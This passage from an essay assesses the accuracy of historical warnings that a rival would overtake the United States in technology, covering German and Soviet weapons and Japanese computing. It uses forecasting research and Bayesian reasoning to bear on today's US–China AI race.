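|---|---|---|
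| Prominent people warned of it | Hit | False alarm |
| Few people warned of it | Miss | Correct dismissal |

Someone is always worried about a rival's technology, so a scorer has to decide in advance whose warnings count. One reasonable threshold is a public warning from a senior official or a national commission. Correct dismissals are the hardest of the four to find, because hardly anyone writes a history of a rival that few people expected to pull ahead and that never did.

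Without the misses and correct dismissals, it is impossible to say how much a warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of overtaking before anyone says anything. Suppose also that people hear warnings in 90% of the cases where a rival does overtake and in 60% of the cases where it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative. In 100 such cases, the 20 overtakings come with 18 warnings and the other 80 cases come with 48. Only 18 of the 66 warnings are hits, so hearing one raises the chance of overtaking from 20% to about 27%. By Bayes' theorem:

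P(overtaking | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

Hearing no warning would be more informative. Of the 34 quiet cases, only two end in an overtaking, which is about 6%.

A source that gives warnings more selectively changes the result a great deal:

| Source | Warns when the rival overtakes | Warns when it does not | Chance of overtaking after a warning | Chance after no warning |
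|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Warns selectively | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% | (never happens) |

The selective source misses three times as many overtakings as the ready one, but its warnings are much better evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the first two percentages, which is 7 for the selective source and 1.5 for the ready one. Warnings from two ready sources that reached their conclusions independently would raise the chance of an overtaking to 36%. If the second source only repeats the first, the chance stays at 27%, however many speeches and reports repeat the warning.

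The result also depends on the starting figure of 20%, and nobody has a good count of how often the second-placed country in a technology overtakes the first. If the starting figure were 50%, a warning from the ready source would raise the chance to 60%. Even a 27% chance of a serious loss can justify a cheap remedy.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) describes intelligence agencies shifting back and forth in how many false alarms or misses they will tolerate, in order to "now get it right". An agency that has just been blamed for a miss has good reason to warn more readily, so its next warning is weaker evidence than its last.

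### Why old warnings are hard to score

Many warnings are too vague to be proved wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. "China could overtake us" is harder to score than either, because it is true even if the chance is 1%.

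Vague words for probability can also mislead the people who act on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put its chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in their report only that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

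If a warning has no date, its author can always say the event is still to come. Mandel and Barnes dealt with undated forecasts by inferring the period from the report in which each one appeared. A scorer can do the same with a warning that accompanies a five-year budget request. It is also fair to allow for some error in timing. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) discusses work by Fye and colleagues (2013), who accepted a forecast if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval. By that rule, a prediction that a rival will overtake in ten years is right if it happens after seven to 13 years.

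Precise forecasts are easier to grade, even when they are bold. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gave numbers for what AI would do and when. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, could therefore check those numbers against what happened. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

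People also change what they mean by leading. China is ahead in top AI papers and far behind in computing power, so someone who predicted Chinese leadership can usually find a measure that fits. It is fairest to score a warning by the measure the speaker used at the time. If an official warned that China would have the best models, a Chinese lead in factory robots doesn't make the warning correct.

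Famous warnings are a distorted sample. Open Philanthropy observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list the failures. People still discuss certain warnings about Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan partly because of how they turned out. Even if three out of four of these were false alarms, the share among all such warnings could be different. To estimate that share, a researcher would have to choose the warnings by a fixed rule, such as every warning in a certain annual report, before looking at the outcomes.

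### False warnings and warnings that worked

A warning can fail to come true because people acted on it. Huntington thought this had happened repeatedly. In his view, declinists "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting", because their alarm leads the country to fix its problems. The Defense Post describes the same difficulty in counterterrorism. If the police hear of a plan to attack a concert and tighten security, and no attack comes, either the tip was wrong or the attackers gave up.

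Huntington's idea that warnings of decline can help prevent it is plausible, but it can excuse any failed warning, because declinists can say they prevented whatever decline didn't come. Anyone who says that a warning worked should therefore have evidence that the danger was real before the response began.

The best evidence is usually in the rival's own records. Suppose officials warn that a rival will have more missiles than the United States in five years, and the United States responds by building 300 instead of the 80 it had planned. If the rival's archives later show that it had always planned to build 100, and did, the warning was accurate and self-defeating, since the rival would have led by 20 if the United States had kept to its plan. If the archives show a plan for 20, the warning was false, even if the extra missiles were useful.

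Scoring this example requires the American plans as well as the rival's, because the response worked by speeding up the United States. If the response was meant to hold the rival back, as with sabotage or export controls, the records should show that the rival's programme was on course until it ran short of something the response had cut off. In either case, the response can't have saved a lead if the rival had already abandoned its programme. If the rival started its programme only after the response, the warning may have helped to cause the danger, as in a security dilemma.

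Records are also imperfect evidence. Governments plan for more than they can build, so a plan to overtake a rival is weaker evidence than a factory equipped to do it. Officials destroy or withhold embarrassing papers, and archives often stay closed for decades. Outsiders can't yet read what China's leaders privately planned for AI before the chip controls of 2022, so "unresolved" is often the right score for recent warnings of this kind.

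### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasts that a technology will exist have a fairly good record. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the ground-warfare technology of 2020, from sources including a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

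That success is weak evidence about warnings of being overtaken. The scorers counted a technology as available if any developed country had it, so a forecast could be right whichever country was ahead. Kott and Perconti also left out vague and undated forecasts and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. Fye and colleagues, who required the date to be roughly right, found much lower success rates of 38% to 39% for technology forecasts over periods of up to ten years and 14% over longer ones.

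Political forecasts are closer to the question of which country will lead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He described the project in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, although expertise in a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Despite its reputation, Tetlock's book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

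In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored some of the project's longest forecasts. A group of 13 people in 1988 and one of 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097, slightly worse than the non-specialists' 0.092.

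The hit and false-alarm rates follow from the study's counts, if any forecast above 50% is treated as a warning:

| Forecasters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear questions, specialists | 74% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear questions, non-specialists | 41% | 2.2% |
| Border questions, specialists | 37% | 1.8% |
| Border questions, non-specialists | 34% | 2.0% |

By the same arithmetic, a warning from the nuclear specialists would raise a 20% chance to about 91%. But these rates are based on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters were also anonymous and had nothing to gain from answering yes, so a company or official who warns in public may well have a much higher false-alarm rate.

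Intelligence analysts have forecast well over shorter periods. Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011, most of which covered a year or less. The analysts judged the actual outcome more likely than not in 94% of cases, and they tended to be underconfident. Warnings about a rival's technology usually cover longer periods, and Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the period grew longer.

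Recent forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four tests of AI ability, specialists had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, had assigned 9.7%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

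These results are a good reason not to dismiss warnings about powerful AI as hype, but they are weak evidence about which country will have it first. A forecaster could underestimate American and Chinese progress equally and still be right about the gap. The tournament's individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. For the gap, the no-change forecast is that Chinese models will keep trailing American ones by about seven months, their average lag since 2023. Anyone who predicts that China will overtake the United States should be able to explain why that forecast will be wrong.

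## Warnings about German and Soviet weapons

Between 1939 and 1961, many Americans feared that a hostile dictatorship had overtaken the United States in a decisive technology, or soon would. They worried first about a German atomic bomb, and later about Soviet bombers, satellites and long-range missiles. Historians have since read many of the secret American estimates and some of the rivals' records, so each warning can be scored on its claims about the rival's current position, the date of overtaking, the consequences and the remedy. American analysts also made the opposite mistake when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came.

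### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The following summer Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd wrote a cautious warning to President Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) thought it "almost certain" that physicists could soon set off a chain reaction in uranium, but "much less certain" that this would lead to bombs, which might be too heavy for an aircraft. He had heard that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that a Berlin institute was repeating American experiments. He gave no date for a German bomb. He asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a supply of ore and some money for experiments, perhaps from private donors.

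Later warnings were bolder. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb research at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German project. He had assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier. The assumption was cautious, but it also helped him argue for more work on his own project.

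German scientists did understand the physics, but that same month their government decided against a bomb programme. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, gives three reasons in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the workers and materials for other weapons. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either.

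The Allies took more than two years to become sure of this. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because it could account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule one out. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that there was no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it became clear that there was no race with Germany.

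Germany made its decision in 1942, before the Americans had achieved a chain reaction and before Allied saboteurs attacked its supply of heavy water in Norway. The prediction of a German bomb was therefore false regardless of the American response. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*, Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger". He could not have known that in 1939. The fear was reasonable then, and arguably until 1942, because the two countries had similar knowledge and neither had committed to building a bomb.

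### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds that further analysis made their forecasts "more precise but less accurate". By July 1948 they were giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb. The CIA gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test (Burr 2009).

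The analysts believed that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore and that Western export controls were keeping it short of equipment. But a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only to make uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew that a bomb would work. Anyone who assumes that today's chip controls are working could make a similar mistake.

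The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate. The most probable date was off by almost four years.

The surprise had serious consequences. Burr writes that the Soviet atomic bomb made Stalin readier to support North Korea's invasion of the South and helped prompt a call within the American government for massive military spending. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a second shock in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb. These surprises probably made Americans more willing to believe the alarming forecasts that followed.

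### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force displayed its new long-range jet bomber, the M-4 or "Bison", near Moscow. Ten bombers flew past the stand, turned round out of sight, and flew past again with eight more. Observers thought they had seen 28 aircraft, and Western analysts extrapolated to a fleet of 800 by 1960. A year later an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad. These were the entire fleet, but analysts assumed that the other bomber bases held similar numbers. In November 1957 the official American estimate was still 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s.

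Soviet factories built only 93 Bisons before production ended in 1963. Even with the Tu-95, a propeller-driven bomber built at the same time, the Soviet fleet stayed far below 600. The Bison also lacked the range to bomb most of the United States and return home. By April 1958 the CIA suspected that production was winding down, and U-2 photographs of a bomber factory in December 1959 confirmed it.

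Belfield describes the growth of the American bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft as a response to the supposed gap. A flypast in 1955 can explain only part of that growth, because most of the aircraft were B-47s, an older bomber that had entered service in 1951. The scare did give the Air Force an argument for building its new B-52s faster.

### Sputnik

The evidence of Soviet progress in rockets was better. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October the same type of rocket put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The Soviet government had announced its satellite plans in advance, so American officials were expecting a launch, but it shocked most of the public. A second Soviet satellite carried a dog into orbit a month later.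 The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958 and had its first successful ICBM test that November.

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a more powerful rocket than any the Americans could fly. The second Sputnik weighed about half a tonne, while the first American satellite weighed 14 kilograms. The launches did not prove that the rocket was a good weapon, because a warhead, unlike a satellite, has to survive re-entry and hit its target. The rocket, which American analysts called the SS-6, was huge because it had to lift a heavy warhead. Its supercooled propellant could not stay in the tanks for long, and a launch could take up to 20 hours to prepare. It was an excellent space rocket, and a version of it carried the first person into orbit in April 1961, but bombers could easily have destroyed it on the ground.

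Many Americans also concluded from the satellite that Soviet schools and laboratories must be better than their own. It was poor evidence for this, because the Soviet government had concentrated its best engineers on rockets and the country was behind in computers and semiconductors. In 1956 the US Army had tested a rocket that could probably have reached orbit with one more working stage, but Eisenhower's administration had chosen a slower programme for its satellite.

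In 1958 the government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency for military research and NASA for space. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The first American satellite was already in orbit by then, so these measures did not contribute to it. They did bring long-term benefits, such as the research agency's later funding of the computer network that grew into the internet. The country could have justified them without believing that Soviet science was ahead.

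### The missile gap

A panel of outside experts sent Eisenhower the most influential warning on 7 November 1957, four days after the Soviet Union launched a dog into orbit. The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman. Eisenhower had asked how to protect civilians from a nuclear attack. The panel replied that their safety depended mainly on the American bomber force, which a surprise attack could destroy on the ground. It thought the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and might be able to attack with ICBMs by 1959. Soviet production of long-range bombers was low, which was evidence against a bomber gap, but the panel treated it as evidence for a missile gap because it concluded that the Soviets were probably shifting their effort to missiles.

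The panel wanted perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off as soon as radar gave warning. It also proposed raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would have cost $19 billion over five years, and further defences for civilians another $25 billion. Together they would have raised the $38 billion annual defence budget by about 23%. Eisenhower kept the report secret and rejected much of its advice, but its conclusions leaked to the press.

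The high estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers came from intelligence agencies, which judged in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Popular accounts often trace the claim that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles to the Gaither report, but its main text contains no count of Soviet ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares later forecasts with the actual number of launchers. The table adds figures from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and from the September 1961 estimate.

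| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
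| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The forecasts were too high partly because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, which led analysts to expect them to deploy it widely. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact.

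Evidence against a large Soviet missile force was available by 1960. A panel of advisers had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test launches by mid-1959 but found only 25, so it gave up the idea that the Soviets were running a crash programme. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was possible, because spy planes had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union.

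Satellite photographs and a spy settled the argument over the missile gap. The first usable photographs arrived in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American contacts that the gap was a hoax. The national estimate of 21 September 1961, published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for a better missile. That decision came before the United States had any ICBMs in service, so the American build-up did not prevent the gap.

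Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, later described the finding as four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. Belfield repeats this account and dates the finding to the estimate of 7 June 1961. The declassified texts don't support that date, because the June estimate gave 50 to 100 launchers and the September one gave at least ten. But later analysis put the number of Soviet missiles at four, so Ellsberg's ratio of ten to one is about right.

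The fear was better founded in Europe, because the September estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs as well, around 1970. By then the United States had missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so a larger Soviet force could not disarm it as the Gaither panel had feared.

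John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed him in July 1960. Some historians suspect Kennedy knew from then on that the gap was a fiction, but the estimates of the time make this doubtful. On 1 August the CIA still forecast 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, although most agencies thought only about ten were in place. Kennedy could honestly have feared a future gap, but he had little basis for treating it as established. In February 1961, a few weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States.

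### Mistaken races and prudent responses

Belfield argues that in the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up, the United States was racing against rivals that were not racing. He estimates that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and fear of a missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. He worries that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China, and advises them to check that a rival is racing before they join in. He also advises them to be wary of secrecy, which he thinks helped both myths persist.

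His estimate for ICBMs is probably too high. Eisenhower had made them a top national priority in 1955, and the first American test flight failed in June 1957, before Sputnik. The missile gap therefore explains how many ICBMs the United States built better than when they arrived. Belfield also suggests that the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever, on 30 October 1961, was a reply to an American speech nine days earlier that exposed Soviet weakness. But Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech. The estimate of a decade for nuclear weapons is more plausible, since governments might not have paid for such a project in peacetime, but nobody can test it.

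Several readers objected in the comments on Belfield's essay. One accused him of hindsight bias, arguing that a murderous regime might have built the bomb first and that American leaders had to act on what they knew. Belfield largely agreed. He had already called the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", and he replied that the arms build-ups continued even after better information arrived. Another reader pointed out that he mentioned the underestimate of the Soviet bomb but drew his lessons only from the overestimates. Belfield answered that he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale and had not tried to show which error is more common.

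Both objections are sound, and they limit what the essay can prove. Still, the Soviet cases suggest that whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a rival depends on what they are predicting. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and the first thermonuclear test surprised them too, but they greatly overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build. A country can develop its first weapon with a few good laboratories, but building a large force takes years of production, which its government may decide it doesn't want.

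Even a mistaken warning can justify a response if the danger is great and the response is cheap enough. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of America's GDP in its most expensive year, which was reasonable in 1942 as insurance against Hitler having the only atomic bomb. This justification was weak by the end of 1943 and gone by the end of 1944. The project continued because its leaders now meant to use the bomb against Japan and because, as one of Belfield's readers argued, people find it hard to abandon a project after investing heavily in it.

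The Gaither panel's proposals varied in the same way. Keeping bombers ready to take off was prudent whether or not the Soviets had missiles, because Soviet bombers could already attack American bases. Speeding up missile development was also sensible in 1957, when the Soviets had tested an ICBM and the Americans had not yet tested one successfully. It is harder to justify a force of 600 missiles, and harder still to justify the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that the United States deployed after it knew there was no missile gap.

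The most useful spending was on information. In January 1960, Lyndon Johnson chaired a hostile Senate hearing at which Dulles had to explain why the CIA was no longer predicting a crash programme. In 1967, as president, Johnson said that satellite photographs alone had been worth ten times the cost of the space programme. He admitted that before the photographs existed, "we were building things we didn't need to build."

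| Warning or forecast | Rival's current position | Overtaking | Cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–42 | Right in 1939, too high by mid-1942 | False alarm: Compton feared bombs in 1943, and Germany never built one | Untested, but the fear was reasonable | Prudent until about 1943, though it did not stop Germany |
| Soviet bomb, 1946–49 | Too low | Soviet bomb came almost four years before the most probable date | Real: Stalin became readier to back war in Korea | Export controls failed to prevent it |
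| Bomber gap, 1955–57 | Too high: 18 aircraft looked like 28 | False alarm: 800 expected by 1960, 93 Bisons ever built | Untested | Larger than necessary, though much of it predated the scare |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Right about rockets, wrong about science in general | Real in rockets, false alarm in science | Mostly lost prestige | Useful for other reasons |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Right about early tests, far too high on numbers | False alarm: 140–200 expected in mid-1961, 4 existed | Untested at the time, and absent when the Soviets led around 1970 | Bomber alert prudent, missile build-up excessive |

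## Warnings about Japanese computers and chips

In the 1980s many American officials, executives and scientists feared that Japan, a US ally, would overtake the United States in computers. Japanese companies had already taken much of the world market for cars and televisions. The American warnings can be scored on the same four claims as the warnings about German and Soviet weapons. The warning about memory chips largely came true, but the one about artificial intelligence did not.

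### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981. Engineers had defined the first four generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. MITI instead defined the fifth by what it wanted computers of the 1990s to do, which was to converse in ordinary language, understand pictures, learn and draw conclusions.

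The planned machines would run logic programs. In logic programming, a programmer gives the computer facts ("Aiko is Ken's parent", "Ken is Yumi's parent") and rules ("a parent's parent is a grandparent"), then asks a question, such as who Yumi's grandparents are. The computer finds the answer by proving it from the facts and rules. Each use of a rule counts as one logical inference. Many proofs have parts that don't depend on each other, so a machine with hundreds of processors can work on them in parallel. A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and a billion.

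In April 1982 MITI set up an institute called ICOT in Tokyo to run the project. ICOT started with about 40 researchers, all under 35, on loan mainly from eight electronics companies. The government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final cost as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. This was a modest sum for the industry, since IBM alone spent well over $1 billion on research in 1982.

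In a 1983 book, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan had a national plan to build machines that could reason with knowledge, while the United States had none. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the source of wealth, so such machines would make every industry more productive. In *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of the book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that the technology would give Japan an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the mid-1990s. They wanted the United States to start its own large project at once, and warned in the book that it might otherwise become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

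Feigenbaum, who warned about Japan's computer project, had a professional and financial stake in AI. He specialised in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. American military funding for AI had fallen sharply in the 1970s, and the historian Colin Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used Japan to win it back. According to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Feigenbaum praised the project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. The praise and the warnings could both have been sincere, because someone who believed in expert systems would have admired the Japanese plan and feared it too.

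Garvey also calls the threat empty because the project planned no commercial products. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, likewise say that industrial competitiveness was never its goal. But the Japanese announcement, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote, promised to help the country's computer industry and provide Japan with "bargaining power". Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that Japan hoped to gain economically, but they overestimated the project's chance of success. They themselves reported that some of the companies had sent researchers only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to be an international embarrassment.

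### McCarthy's forecast and the result

In 1983, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, made a much better forecast in a review of the book for the magazine Reason, published in April 1984. McCarthy (1984), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, considered parallel machines for logic programs "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that ICOT would build them. He doubted that ICOT could make computers intelligent in ten years, because goals such as common sense needed "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

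McCarthy applied the same reasoning to the proposed American response. The Apollo programme could follow a plan to the Moon because it needed no new scientific discoveries, and its managers cut whatever the plan didn't require. McCarthy thought such cuts would be disastrous in a field where nobody could tell which research would matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, another early AI researcher, also doubted the Japanese project's larger aims. In The New York Review of Books in October 1983, he predicted that it would produce "remarkable hardware" but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

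The machines worked, as McCarthy had expected. In October 1989 ICOT showed American scientists a computer with 16 processors and said it had built one with 64, still far short of the 1,000 it had promised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). By the end of the project ICOT had about 1,000 processors in total, though its largest machine had 512. In a 1993 evaluation, Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe reported a speed of 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. ICOT reported that one theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one.

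The project failed to meet its larger goals. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that its applications never got beyond demonstrations. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. ICOT nevertheless declared success in 1993, and a report by the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), praised the project's use of logic and its gains from parallel processing. These verdicts are compatible because Bibel judged the technical research and the newspaper judged the attempt to take the lead in computing.

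McCarthy's explanation covers only part of the failure. A logic machine can use only the facts and rules that people have written down for it, so making it faster could not give it common sense. The project also failed for commercial reasons. Ordinary processors kept getting faster, and their makers could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of buyers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had themselves written that information technology doubled in power about every two years. At that rate, a special machine that takes six years to develop must be eight times as powerful as the ordinary computers available when work begins just to match those available when it ends.

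Customers also had little reason to buy a machine that could not run their existing software. ICOT had based its work on Prolog, a logic language that few programmers used, which helped put off the Japanese manufacturers who were supposed to benefit. After the project ended, ICOT spent two years adapting its software to run on ordinary computers. It had been right about the value of parallel processing, and the chips that train today's AI models depend on it. But those chips do arithmetic to adjust a model's weights, while ICOT's machines were built to prove statements from rules.

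The prediction that Japan would dominate computing by the mid-1990s was therefore a false alarm. It was not self-defeating, because the project fell short because of choices made within it and not because of anything the United States did.

### The American response

The United States spent more on its response than Japan spent on its project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put an extra $1 billion into its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, according to the history *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA planned to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and combine them into intelligent machines. To win over the armed forces, it promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy.

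Feigenbaum later said that his book "definitely helped sell that project", especially to congressional staff. According to Roland, better chips, President Reagan's military build-up and the effect of "smart" weapons in the Falklands War of 1982 also helped the programme win funding. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, presented the programme to Congress as a response to both the Soviet Union and Japan.

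Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence, but it had some technical successes. It supported the parallel computers of Thinking Machines Corporation, one of which was the world's fastest when the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers began in June 1993. The company went bankrupt the next year. John Alic notes in *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that about 90% of the company's machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. Alic found few civilian benefits by 2003 but thought it "misleading" to call the programme a failure, since its goals had kept changing and military technology takes decades to mature. DARPA had sensibly moved from machine intelligence to fast numerical computing, so the programme's successes are little evidence that the warning about intelligent machines was right.

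In 1982, American companies incorporated their own research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which was based in Austin, Texas. The Japanese project may have prompted them, but the book could not have, because it came out later. Garvey mistakenly presents MCC as a response that followed the book within months. MCC did research in software, chip packaging and AI, and its members could use the results. Its best-known project, Cyc, tried to give computers common sense by having people write down millions of everyday facts. MCC launched several small companies, but it never produced a technology that changed the balance with Japan, and its members voted to close it in 2000.

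The fear of Japan also loosened a rule. Under American antitrust law, anyone harmed by an illegal agreement between competitors could sue for three times their losses. Companies said this made them afraid to do research together. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 made two main changes:

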